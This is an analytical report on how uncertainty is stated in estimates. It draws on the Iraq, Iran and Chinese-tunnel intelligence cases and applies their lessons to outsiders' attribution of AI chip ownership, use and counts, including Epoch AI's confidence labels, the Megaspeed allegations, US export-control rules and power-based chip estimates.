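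The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sided with the State Department. It concluded that the intelligence did not support the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that the information available at the time pointed to the tubes being for rockets. It also found that the CIA had wrongly told its readers that the tubes' dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge design. According to Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in March 2003, just before the invasion, that his inspectors had no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found neither a restarted nuclear programme nor stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

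#### Layering

The Senate committee called one of the faults it found "layering". Analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the doubts about them, so later analysts treated probable claims as fact.

An example with invented figures shows how much doubt can be lost this way. An analyst gives each of the four steps below an 80% chance of being true if the earlier steps are true. The steps simplify the reasoning about the tubes.

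| Step | Chance of this step | Chance that every step so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes are for centrifuges | 80% | 80% |
| The centrifuges belong to a restarted weapons programme | 80% | 64% |
| The programme will enrich enough uranium within the decade | 80% | 51% |
| Iraq will turn the uranium into a working weapon | 80% | 41% |

If a conclusion depends on four steps that are each "likely" at 80%, its probability is about 41% (0.8⁴), which counts as "unlikely" on the American scale. An analyst who drops the doubt after each step will present it as 80%.

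The 41% is the chance that every step in this chain is true, but Iraq could also have built a bomb another way. The Department of Energy used this reasoning when it rejected the tubes as evidence but still accepted that Iraq had a nuclear programme. A second line of evidence can justify a higher overall estimate if it is independent of the first. In 2002 independence was hard to judge, because once analysts believed that Iraq had a programme, they saw ordinary purchases of magnets and machine tools as support for that belief.

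In satellite images, analysts saw tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons at Iraqi ammunition depots. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons and then, with some other indications, that it was making them again. The presidential WMD Commission (2005), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that analysts had relied too heavily on the trucks. It also found that they had not realised the United States was photographing the sites more often than before, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the extra photographs. Similarly, an analyst who switches from monthly to weekly images of a data centre could wrongly conclude that construction has sped up.

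#### The public version

In the secret estimate, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons, then wrote that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500. In the unclassified paper they published the same month, they still wrote that Iraq probably had a few hundred tonnes, but left out the admission. The Senate committee concluded that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

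Britain's government did something similar in its September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Butler review (2004), an inquiry led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make clear the intelligence committee's warnings about how limited its information was. The review also described a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom, which is close to what the Americans called layering. In the United States, the failure over Iraq's weapons led to the reforms behind ICD 203.

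### A definition in a footnote: Iran, 2007

Five years later the agencies worded an estimate much more carefully, but readers still misunderstood it, this time as more reassuring than it was. In December 2007 they released the main judgements of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reproduces the text, which opens with the high-confidence judgement that "Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003 and has a footnote mark after the word "program".

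The footnote limited the phrase to designing and building warheads and to secret work on converting and enriching uranium. It excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors, which was continuing. The declared enrichment worried other governments most, because making the uranium is usually the slowest part of building a first bomb, and a country that can enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. Clawson (2007), in *How Much Does Weaponization Matter?*, argued the day after the release that Iran might merely have changed the order of its work, which would not delay a bomb at all. The agencies wrote in the second half of the opening sentence that Iran was at least keeping its options open, and later that it could probably produce enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015.

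Few people read that far. CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a later case study, says that the uproar over the "eye-popping first clause" overshadowed the other findings. The clause was more striking because the agencies had judged with high confidence in their previous estimate, in 2005, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that the drafters had buried an extremely narrow definition in the footnote. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, thought that the estimate had removed any grounds for American military action for the foreseeable future.

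The judgement has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, with only scattered activity afterwards. But the drafters did not put the definition where readers would see it. They could have begun: "Iran is still enriching uranium, which is the slowest step towards a bomb. We judge with high confidence that it stopped designing warheads in 2003." In estimates of AI compute, "owns", "uses" and "operational" can mislead in the same way if their definitions are on a separate methodology page.

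### Tunnels and warheads: the Karber study, 2011

Outsiders working from open sources can make the same mistakes as agencies. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, drew wide attention with a study of the tunnels where China's missile forces hide their weapons. His students translated some 1.5 million Chinese characters over three years, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The tunnels might run for 3,000 miles, and Karber asked why China would need so many to protect the roughly 300 warheads that American agencies thought it had. *China's Nuke Arsenal May Be Bigger Than We Thought* (2011) reported his argument that China could have as many as 3,000 warheads, based on the tunnels and the growing number of missiles. Western estimates then ranged from 80 to 400.

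The argument treats the size of a container as evidence of its contents, as Air Force analysts had done with factory floor space. A country with few warheads may need more tunnel for each one, because an enemy could hope to destroy them all in one strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) made this point and suggested that Karber look at America's nuclear history. In the late 1970s President Carter's administration planned to shuttle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to hit. Counting the shelters and assuming that each held a missile would have overstated the number of missiles by a factor of 23.

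The warhead figure also had a weak source. SpaceWar's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* describes the study's material as ranging from a 400-page manual by the Chinese missile forces to a fictionalised television show. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists tracked down the original document behind the number. His colleague Lewis (2011) wrote that it was "simply not a reliable source for the size of China's nuclear arsenal". Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, objected that Karber had extrapolated from decades-old estimates. Zhang estimated the arsenal at a few hundred warheads, based partly on information about China's stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. This method is better because those stocks limit how many warheads China could have, regardless of the length of its tunnels.

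In *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (2011), Kulacki pointed out that most of Karber's research concerned the tunnels, and that he was disputing only the claims about warheads. But the headlines were almost entirely about the warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011) collected several, including one that described China as "hiding up to 3,000 nuclear warheads in secret tunnels".

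Karber defended the figure by saying that even the most conservative assumption gave close to 2,000. He also told *The Washington Post* that he had no idea how many warheads China had, and that nobody else in arms control did either. The second reply is partly right, since outsiders' estimates differed by a factor of five. But if nobody knows, the honest response is a wide range that includes the low figures, not a number ten times higher than most.

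A defence official said at the time that there was "no change in our assessment". In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, below the figure that Karber had found too small to believe. China then expanded its arsenal quickly, and by 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads and expected over 1,000 by 2030. This growth doesn't vindicate the study, because Karber was describing weapons that he thought might already exist, not forecasting new ones.

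### Was the trouble wording, analysis or politics?

Better wording would have helped least with the missile gap. The drafters of the 1958 estimate had said that 500 was not a forecast, but their readers used it as one. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had worked on the estimates, argued in a 1968 paper, released as CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), that the estimates had "contributed to" the crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed the shock of Soviet successes and the public comparison with American plans. Politics also contributed. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the story that John F. Kennedy knew nothing of the doubts until he became president. Thielmann cites a historian who found that Kennedy chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over those he got from Eisenhower's officials. President Eisenhower stayed calm about the same high forecasts, largely because he had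 asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. He therefore knew the forecasters' record, which helped him more than better wording would have.

The agencies also felt that they couldn't stay silent. In February 1961 Sherman Kent wrote in a draft briefing note that the evidence on Soviet ICBM production and deployment was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely", but he thought the threat was too important for that. He also wrote that the agencies did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Yet the estimate they issued four months later gave a range whose lowest figure was more than ten times the true number. A range that reflected Kent's admission would have started near zero.

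Opinions differ on who was to blame in the Iraqi case. Levi (2004), in *Technical Difficulties*, noted that some critics faulted the CIA's handling of uncertainty and others the administration's exaggeration, but thought both explanations left out technical mistakes such as the one about the tubes. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, though some of its Democratic members disagreed. The WMD Commission agreed that there had been no such pressure, but said analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. In 2008 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the committee's chairman, said the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

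Some insiders think no phrasing would have prevented the war. Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the judgements less certain but would not have reversed them, because Iraq's past behaviour made it reasonable to suspect it had weapons. Both arguments are strong when applied to the president and his advisers, but weaker for Congress and the public, who had not yet decided and were relying on a paper without the caveats. Nobody can know how many votes an honest "41%" would have changed, but officials who remove doubts from a public document presumably expect those doubts to matter.

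The 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran is the clearest evidence that wording can change what a government does. In *Decision Points*, Bush recalled that it tied his hands. He asked how he could explain using the military against the nuclear facilities of a country that, according to his own intelligence agencies, had no active nuclear weapons programme. The agencies had made the narrower claim that Iran had stopped the parts of the programme listed in a footnote.

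## How sure can an outsider be about who owns and who uses the chips?

Outsiders who track AI compute rely on public information. A company that builds a large data centre has to deal with county officials, investors, lenders and suppliers, and some of those dealings become public. Outsiders can usually find out who is building a data centre and often who owns the chips inside it, but they have more trouble finding out whose AI runs on those chips.

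### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What an outsider can learn from it | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Land records and building permits | Who owns the site or is building on it, sometimes under an unfamiliar subsidiary's name | Who owns and uses the chips |
| Tax agreements with a county or city | Who promised to invest, and sometimes who will own the equipment | Who will use the equipment |
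| Company filings | Large customers, leases and debts | Which building the money relates to |
| Building and cooling design | How much hardware fits, and sometimes which cloud company designed the site | Who rents the chips |
| Announced deals | The chip owner and user that the companies intend | Whether the plan went ahead |
| Press reports and analysts' notes | Any role | How the source knows |

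Different companies fill almost every role in Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer Crusoe built the site in Abilene, Texas, Vantage is building two others, and other firms are building the rest. The chip owners are known only from announcements in 2025, which named SoftBank as the owner at two sites and Oracle at the other five. OpenAI is the intended user of all seven. In April 2026 only Abilene was running. The chips for the other six sites had not arrived, so their ownership and use were still only planned.

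Plans like these can change. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the 900 MW site next door. An analyst could not have told from a satellite image of the land which company would use it.

Filings sometimes let analysts work out a user by elimination. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in early 2026 that two customers brought in 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue, and that no other customer brought in more than 10%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was spending at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. This puts a ceiling on Meta's use without anyone naming Meta, but the ceiling holds only if the other two customers were identified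 correctly, and it doesn't show which buildings Meta was using.

Analysts can also infer one field of a database from another. When no company has disclosed the chip type at a site, Epoch AI often infers it from the chip owner. If the owner is Google, the chips are probably TPUs, which Google designs. This is sensible, but if the owner is wrong, the chip type and the total in H100e will be wrong too. An analyst who then cited the TPUs as evidence that Google owned the site would be arguing in a circle, like the reviewers who checked the Belgrade coordinates against a database holding the same coordinates.

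Trackers haven't found every data centre, so adding up the known ones can't show how many chips a company owns in total. Epoch AI instead divides Nvidia's sales among buyers, but Nvidia discloses only what groups of customers bought. Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers" for much of 2025, and slightly over half to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, for the quarter ending in January 2026. To split these groups, Epoch AI uses figures from financial analysts, such as Bloomberg's estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, and checks some of them against the companies' capital spending.

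The "Other" category is what remains after subtracting the estimates for every other owner, so it includes any errors in those estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) disclosed that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100e, or around 5% of the world total.

### Three labels without numbers

In its database of data centres, Epoch AI names a chip owner and the AI labs that use each site, and labels each name "#confident", "#likely" or "#speculative". For example, it records Abilene's owner as "Oracle #confident". Epoch AI's field guide lists the labels but gives no percentages for them.

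A reader can safely infer that Epoch AI is surer of a "#confident" owner than of a "#likely" one, but can only guess how much surer. If "#likely" means 55–80%, as it does in American intelligence reports, about four to nine of every 20 entries with that label are wrong. If it means 66–100%, as the IPCC defines it, up to about seven are wrong. Someone adding up one company's sites needs to know which definition applies.

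It is also unclear what the labels measure. "Likely" describes probability, while "confident" and "speculative" could describe the quality of the evidence. An analyst who sees a 60% chance that a company is the tenant, based on one unnamed source, could reasonably choose either "#likely" or "#speculative".

A reader also can't tell whether a label describes only who uses a site or also how much of it they use. At least one industry analyst claims that Amazon has allocated its data centre in Mississippi, which has about 200,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI considers it likely that Anthropic is the only user, but less obvious than at Amazon's larger campus in Indiana. That campus has about 470,000 H100e, and Amazon is widely reported to have built it for Anthropic. For the Mississippi site, "Anthropic #likely" could mean that Anthropic probably uses some of it or probably uses all of it.

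Suppose an analyst is sure that Anthropic uses 470,000 H100e in Indiana, and gives a 75% chance that it uses all 200,000 H100e at the Mississippi site and a 25% chance that it uses none. The average total is 620,000 H100e (470,000 + 0.75 × 200,000), but the true total would be either 470,000 or 670,000. In a case like this, readers learn more from the two possible totals and their probabilities than from a single figure with a margin of error.

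#### What a blank means

In late November 2026, the database covered 96 sites, up from 86 in September. A separate table lists batches of chips by site and date, with an owner and user for each batch.

| | Owner filled in | User filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (96) | 86 (90%) | 71 (74%) |
| Batches of chips (248) | 218 (88%) | 161 (65%) |

The gap between the columns fits the general pattern that users are harder to identify than owners, but Epoch AI does not explain what an empty field means. The analysts may have searched and found nothing, found several candidates and preferred none, or not looked yet. A blank may also be correct, because Epoch AI defines users as AI labs, so a site where a social media company runs only its advertising systems would have no user to list. The 25 sites without a listed user are therefore not necessarily idle, and their users are not necessarily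 impossible to identify.

The blank entries probably aren't spread evenly either, because labs that announce their deals are easier to record than customers that rent quietly. A chart of the 71 completed sites by user would therefore probably exaggerate those labs' share.

### Google DeepMind's 46%

Some doubts about users remain even when the owner is obvious. At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google doesn't publish how many of them go to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so Epoch AI estimates the share with a formula:

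DeepMind's share = (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud) + (non-cloud share × DeepMind's part of the rest)

With the median inputs, that is (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46, or 46%.

Only the 50% comes from Google, whose parent company's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. The other two inputs are judgements with wide ranges. DeepMind has a share of the cloud half because businesses use its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI puts that share at 35% (range 20% to 61%), mainly because Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It puts DeepMind's share of the non-cloud half at 57% (range 40% to 81%). Spending on research supports a higher share, since Google's parent spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research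 and development. Advertising supports a lower one, since Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show people.

The resulting 90% interval for DeepMind's share is 32% to 67%. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of Google's H100e were installed and running. Even if that number were exactly right, DeepMind could have had from about 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e. That range is about as wide as Epoch AI's whole estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million.

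One piece of evidence suggests the share is in the upper half of the range. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training, which Epoch AI takes to include research. If Gemini's business customers used another 17.5% (half of 35%), the total would be about 57.5%, not counting people who use Gemini for free.

Part of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's compute would remain even if Google disclosed how it uses its chips, because the total depends on which chips count as DeepMind's. For example, Gemini models write the summaries at the top of many Google search results, and the chips running them could be assigned to DeepMind, which built the model, or to the search division, which runs the product. Epoch AI counts chips running DeepMind's models as DeepMind compute, and considers its range wide enough to cover any remaining doubts about definitions. Readers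 therefore can't tell how much of the range better information would remove. It would be clearer to publish one estimate for research and development, which Epoch AI tentatively puts at around 1 million H100e, and another that adds the chips serving users.

Epoch AI makes a similar estimate for Meta's AI laboratory, giving it 52% of Meta's working chips with a range of 33% to 81%. It calls the assumption "vibe-sy" and bases it partly on a remark that industry analysts made on a podcast. Readers can tell from this description that the range reflects a judgement, which they could not have guessed from the two-digit figures.

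### Whose compute runs a cloud company's copy of a model?

Businesses can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider's chips then run the developer's model, but the developer may not be able to use them for its own research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this capacity changes a developer's total by about 10% to 25%.

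Epoch AI uses each company's accounts to decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve that company's models. Anthropic pays for these chips and counts all the sales as its own revenue, so Epoch AI includes them. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models as revenue and didn't pay for the chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

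This is reasonable for each company separately, but it makes the companies harder to compare. The table shows the estimates for the end of 2025 under each possible rule.

| Treatment of cloud-hosted models | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's choice: exclude for OpenAI, include for Anthropic | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Exclude for both | 1.74 million | About 1.07 million | About 61% |
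| Include for both | Up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% or more |

Anthropic looks closest to OpenAI under the mixed rule. The ranking is the same in every row, but a report that Anthropic has "two-thirds of OpenAI's compute" relies partly on a difference in accounting. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI covers doubts about OpenAI's power figures and which chips it used, but not the choice of accounting rule, so a reader has to allow for that separately.

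The better definition depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute Anthropic could switch to training its next model should leave out the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their customers, but an estimate of how much of the world's compute runs Claude should include them. The argument for counting Microsoft's chips in OpenAI's total became weaker in April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving any share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

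### When an owner may be hiding

Google and Anthropic publish incomplete information, but they don't disguise who they are. Chinese buyers, however, have a motive to hide their identity by working through other companies, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks through public records, described three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

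- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of the chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers bundled them into much larger contracts.
- Between 2023 and 2025, traders diverted 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

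The chips in the first two routes appear in government procurement records and trade data and are worth about $15 million in total. Megaspeed's imports are worth about 300 times as much, but the claim about them is much weaker. "May" gives no probability, and "ties" could mean anything from a former employer to a Chinese company that gives Megaspeed its orders. C4ADS has better support for its statement that its findings almost certainly understate the diversion, because it examined only six months of procurement records and counted only chips that the documents named.

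#### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to the Thai news site Thairath Online, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Each sale changed the registered owner, but that doesn't show whether the people making the decisions changed too.

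An October 2025 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office repeated press allegations that the company's chief executive lived in Shanghai, that its offices were nearly empty, and that American officials had found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Huang did not respond to questions from *The New York Times*, whose investigation World Trade Scanner reposted as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The Commerce Department would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed raised "many red flags". Nvidia has a commercial reason to defend a large customer, but its denial deserves some weight because it knows things about its customers that outsiders don't.

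The boxes sound damning, but they are modest evidence. Epoch AI assumes that even ordinary buyers take between six weeks and six months to get new chips running. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would find unopened boxes at 30% of honest companies and 60% of smugglers. An analyst who started with a 20% suspicion of smuggling should then raise it to about 33%:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%

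Several such clues could together make a strong case. But many of the public allegations about Megaspeed come from one newspaper investigation, so a senator's letter or another news report that repeats them adds little evidence.

Tom's Hardware reported that a data centre company owned by Bain Capital removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026. After that, any tracker that still listed Megaspeed as the site's user would have been wrong, regardless of who owned Megaspeed.

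Epoch AI credits rented chips to their owner, so a Beijing laboratory that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre adds nothing to China's ownership total. Epoch AI also attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", which is reasonable for following broad trends but doesn't answer regulators' questions.

### Legal tests and practical control

Regulators need rules that companies can apply, so they often use an ownership percentage. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American financial sanctions, treats a company as blocked if sanctioned people together own at least 50% of it. OFAC confirms in its published answers that this rule does not block a company if sanctioned people control it without owning half. A sanctioned person with 49% of the shares and a loyal board can therefore run a company that is not blocked. If a sanctioned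 person owns 50% of a company that owns 50% of another, the second company is blocked too, even though that person has a claim on only a quarter of its profits.

Passing the test doesn't make a transaction safe. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a lawyer who managed a trust linked to a sanctioned Russian oligarch. The lawyer had received advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked, but OFAC found that the oligarch had kept control of the trust's decisions through a proxy. In December 2025, the lawyer agreed to settle for about $1.1 million.

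The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wrote its own 50% rule in September 2025, which would extend restrictions on listed foreign companies to the businesses they own. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the bureau's guidance treats a listed company's large minority stake or an overlapping board as a warning sign. The exporter must then investigate, but the sale is not automatically restricted.

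For advanced chips, another test, based on headquarters, is already in force. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located. SemiAnalysis (2025) illustrated an earlier rule of the same kind with Volvo, which most of its customers see as Swedish but which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

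#### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap. From 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

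"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

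At a site the size of Colossus 1, a customer would cross the licensing threshold with less than 0.3% of the capacity. A tracker that lists the main AI lab at each site would not list such a customer, so readers can't use its user field to judge whether a data centre needs a licence. The bureau also adds together sites that operate as one linked system. The rule still applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, so an outsider who correctly identified every customer on the day of delivery could still be wrong about the site's legal position a year later.

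American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, but they do not give a percentage. Exporters, like readers of "#likely", must therefore decide for themselves what probability the term means, and they face penalties if they decide wrongly.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company has its headquarters in Singapore. A Chinese gaming group owns 30% of it and chose most of its managers, and Singaporean investors own the other 70%. The company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to a laboratory in Beijing.

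| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would it be restricted under a 50% ownership rule if the gaming group were a listed company? | No |
| Does it count as Chinese under the headquarters test? | Probably not |
| Would an exporter that knew about the Beijing customer need a licence to supply the data centre? | Yes |
| Who owns the chips, on Epoch AI's informal definition? | The Singapore company |
| Who can decide what the chips do next year? | Possibly the Chinese group, through its managers |

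All five answers can be true at once. A tracker that wrote "Chinese-controlled" would defensibly answer the last question, but many readers would take it as an answer to the first or second.

### Wording an attribution

Trackers can avoid much of this confusion by writing one claim for each role. Each needs the date of its latest evidence and a probability for every named candidate. Where the analyst doesn't know, the entry should contain the word "unknown" and a reason. For an invented site, "Company X's data centre (#likely)" could become:

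| Role | Judgement | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facility owner | Developer D, 98% | Land record, March 2026 |
| Chip owner | Cloud company C, 90%; Company X, 5%; another party, 5% | Joint announcement, September 2025 |
| Main user | Company X, 60%; Company Z, 15%; another party, 25% | One press report with an unnamed source, October 2026 |
| Financier | Unknown. We searched public loan filings and found none. | Search, November 2026 |

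If an estimate names the "main user", defined as the party using more chips than any other, only one candidate can be correct, and the probabilities must add up to 100% once "another party" is included. If it says only "user", two companies could both qualify, and a reader who saw 60% and 15% would not know whether the remaining 25% meant nobody or somebody else. Including "another party" also means the analyst must estimate the chance that the main user isn't one of the named candidates.

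An estimate that lists a chip's owner or user as "unknown" should give the reason. Researchers may not have looked, they may have looked and found nothing, or the companies may not have decided yet, as with the land beside Abilene before Microsoft took it. Another search might help in the first two cases, but in the third, researchers can only wait.

Assigning probabilities to several roles at 96 sites would take work, and some of the figures would be rough. An easier first step would be to replace "#likely" with the range it stands for, such as "60–85%", wherever it appears. Defining the labels on a separate page would help less, since most readers in the experiments on intelligence reports didn't look at the definitions.

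The objection to numbers is strongest when the claim is an accusation. "A 35% chance that Megaspeed's owners answer to a Chinese company" might appear in a headline as a finding, and the company would have no easy way to disprove it. But "may have ties" does similar damage and gives readers less to argue with. If the analyst has no defensible figure, it is better to report what the records show and stop there:

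"Megaspeed imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to trade records. By one press account, its chief executive has owned it through a Singapore company since November 2023. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has ties to China. As of September 2026, it is not known who directs the company or who has used its chips."

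## How uncertain is a chip count, and how should it be stated?

Outsiders estimate the number of chips at most large sites from the cooling equipment. They estimate how much power the equipment could support, find out or guess which chip the owner installed, and divide the power by what each chip needs. Colossus 1 is an exception because Elon Musk published the number of chips of each type. Without a published count, a figure such as "239,000 chips" depends on several assumptions, and errors in some could change it far more than errors in others.

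### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has five steps.

1. **Cooling.** Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, count the units and measure features such as their fans. A statistical model then converts these features into the heat that each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of products.
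2. **Power.** IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.
3. **Chip type.** Unless someone has disclosed the chips, analysts assume that the site holds whatever its owner was buying about three months before it opened. For a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025, they would assume Nvidia's B200.
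4. **Chip count.** Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead). The server overhead allows for the processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, allows for IT equipment outside the AI servers.
5. **H100e.** H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip.

To get facility power, analysts multiply IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

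The cooling step can be very accurate. Analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, on one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies about 212 MW by the industry's rule of thumb that every three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts.

The method doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts have to estimate its power use from other evidence.

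### A 500 MW site

Suppose analysts estimate that a hypothetical site has 500 MW of IT power. An Nvidia GB200-generation chip needs 1,833 watts including its share of the server, or about 2,090 watts with IT overhead, and counts as 2.53 H100e. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts including its server share and IT overhead.

- **GB200-generation chips:** 500 MW ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 239,000 chips, and 239,000 × 2.53 ≈ 605,000 H100e.
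- **H100s:** 500 MW ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 344,000 chips, which is also 344,000 H100e.

An analyst who assumed that a site full of H100s held the newer chips would understate the number of chips by about 30% and overstate the H100e by about 76%, even if the power estimate were exactly right.

Epoch AI finds that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the 80% range for this site is 357 to 700 MW.

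| True IT power | GB200-generation chips | H100e if they are GB200-generation | H100e if they are H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 MW | 171,000 | 432,000 | 246,000 |
| 500 MW | 239,000 | 605,000 | 344,000 |
| 700 MW | 335,000 | 847,000 | 482,000 |

Whether chip type or power adds more uncertainty depends on how sure the analyst is of the chip type. If a company has named the chip, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about power. If the analyst thinks the two types are equally likely, chip type adds slightly more spread to the H100e estimate than power does (a standard deviation of 0.28 against 0.26, measured on the logarithm of the estimate). If the analyst is 90% sure of the newer chip, chip type adds only about two-thirds as much spread as power. For the number of physical chips, power adds more spread even when the two types are equally likely, because a newer chip needs only 44% more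 power than an older one.

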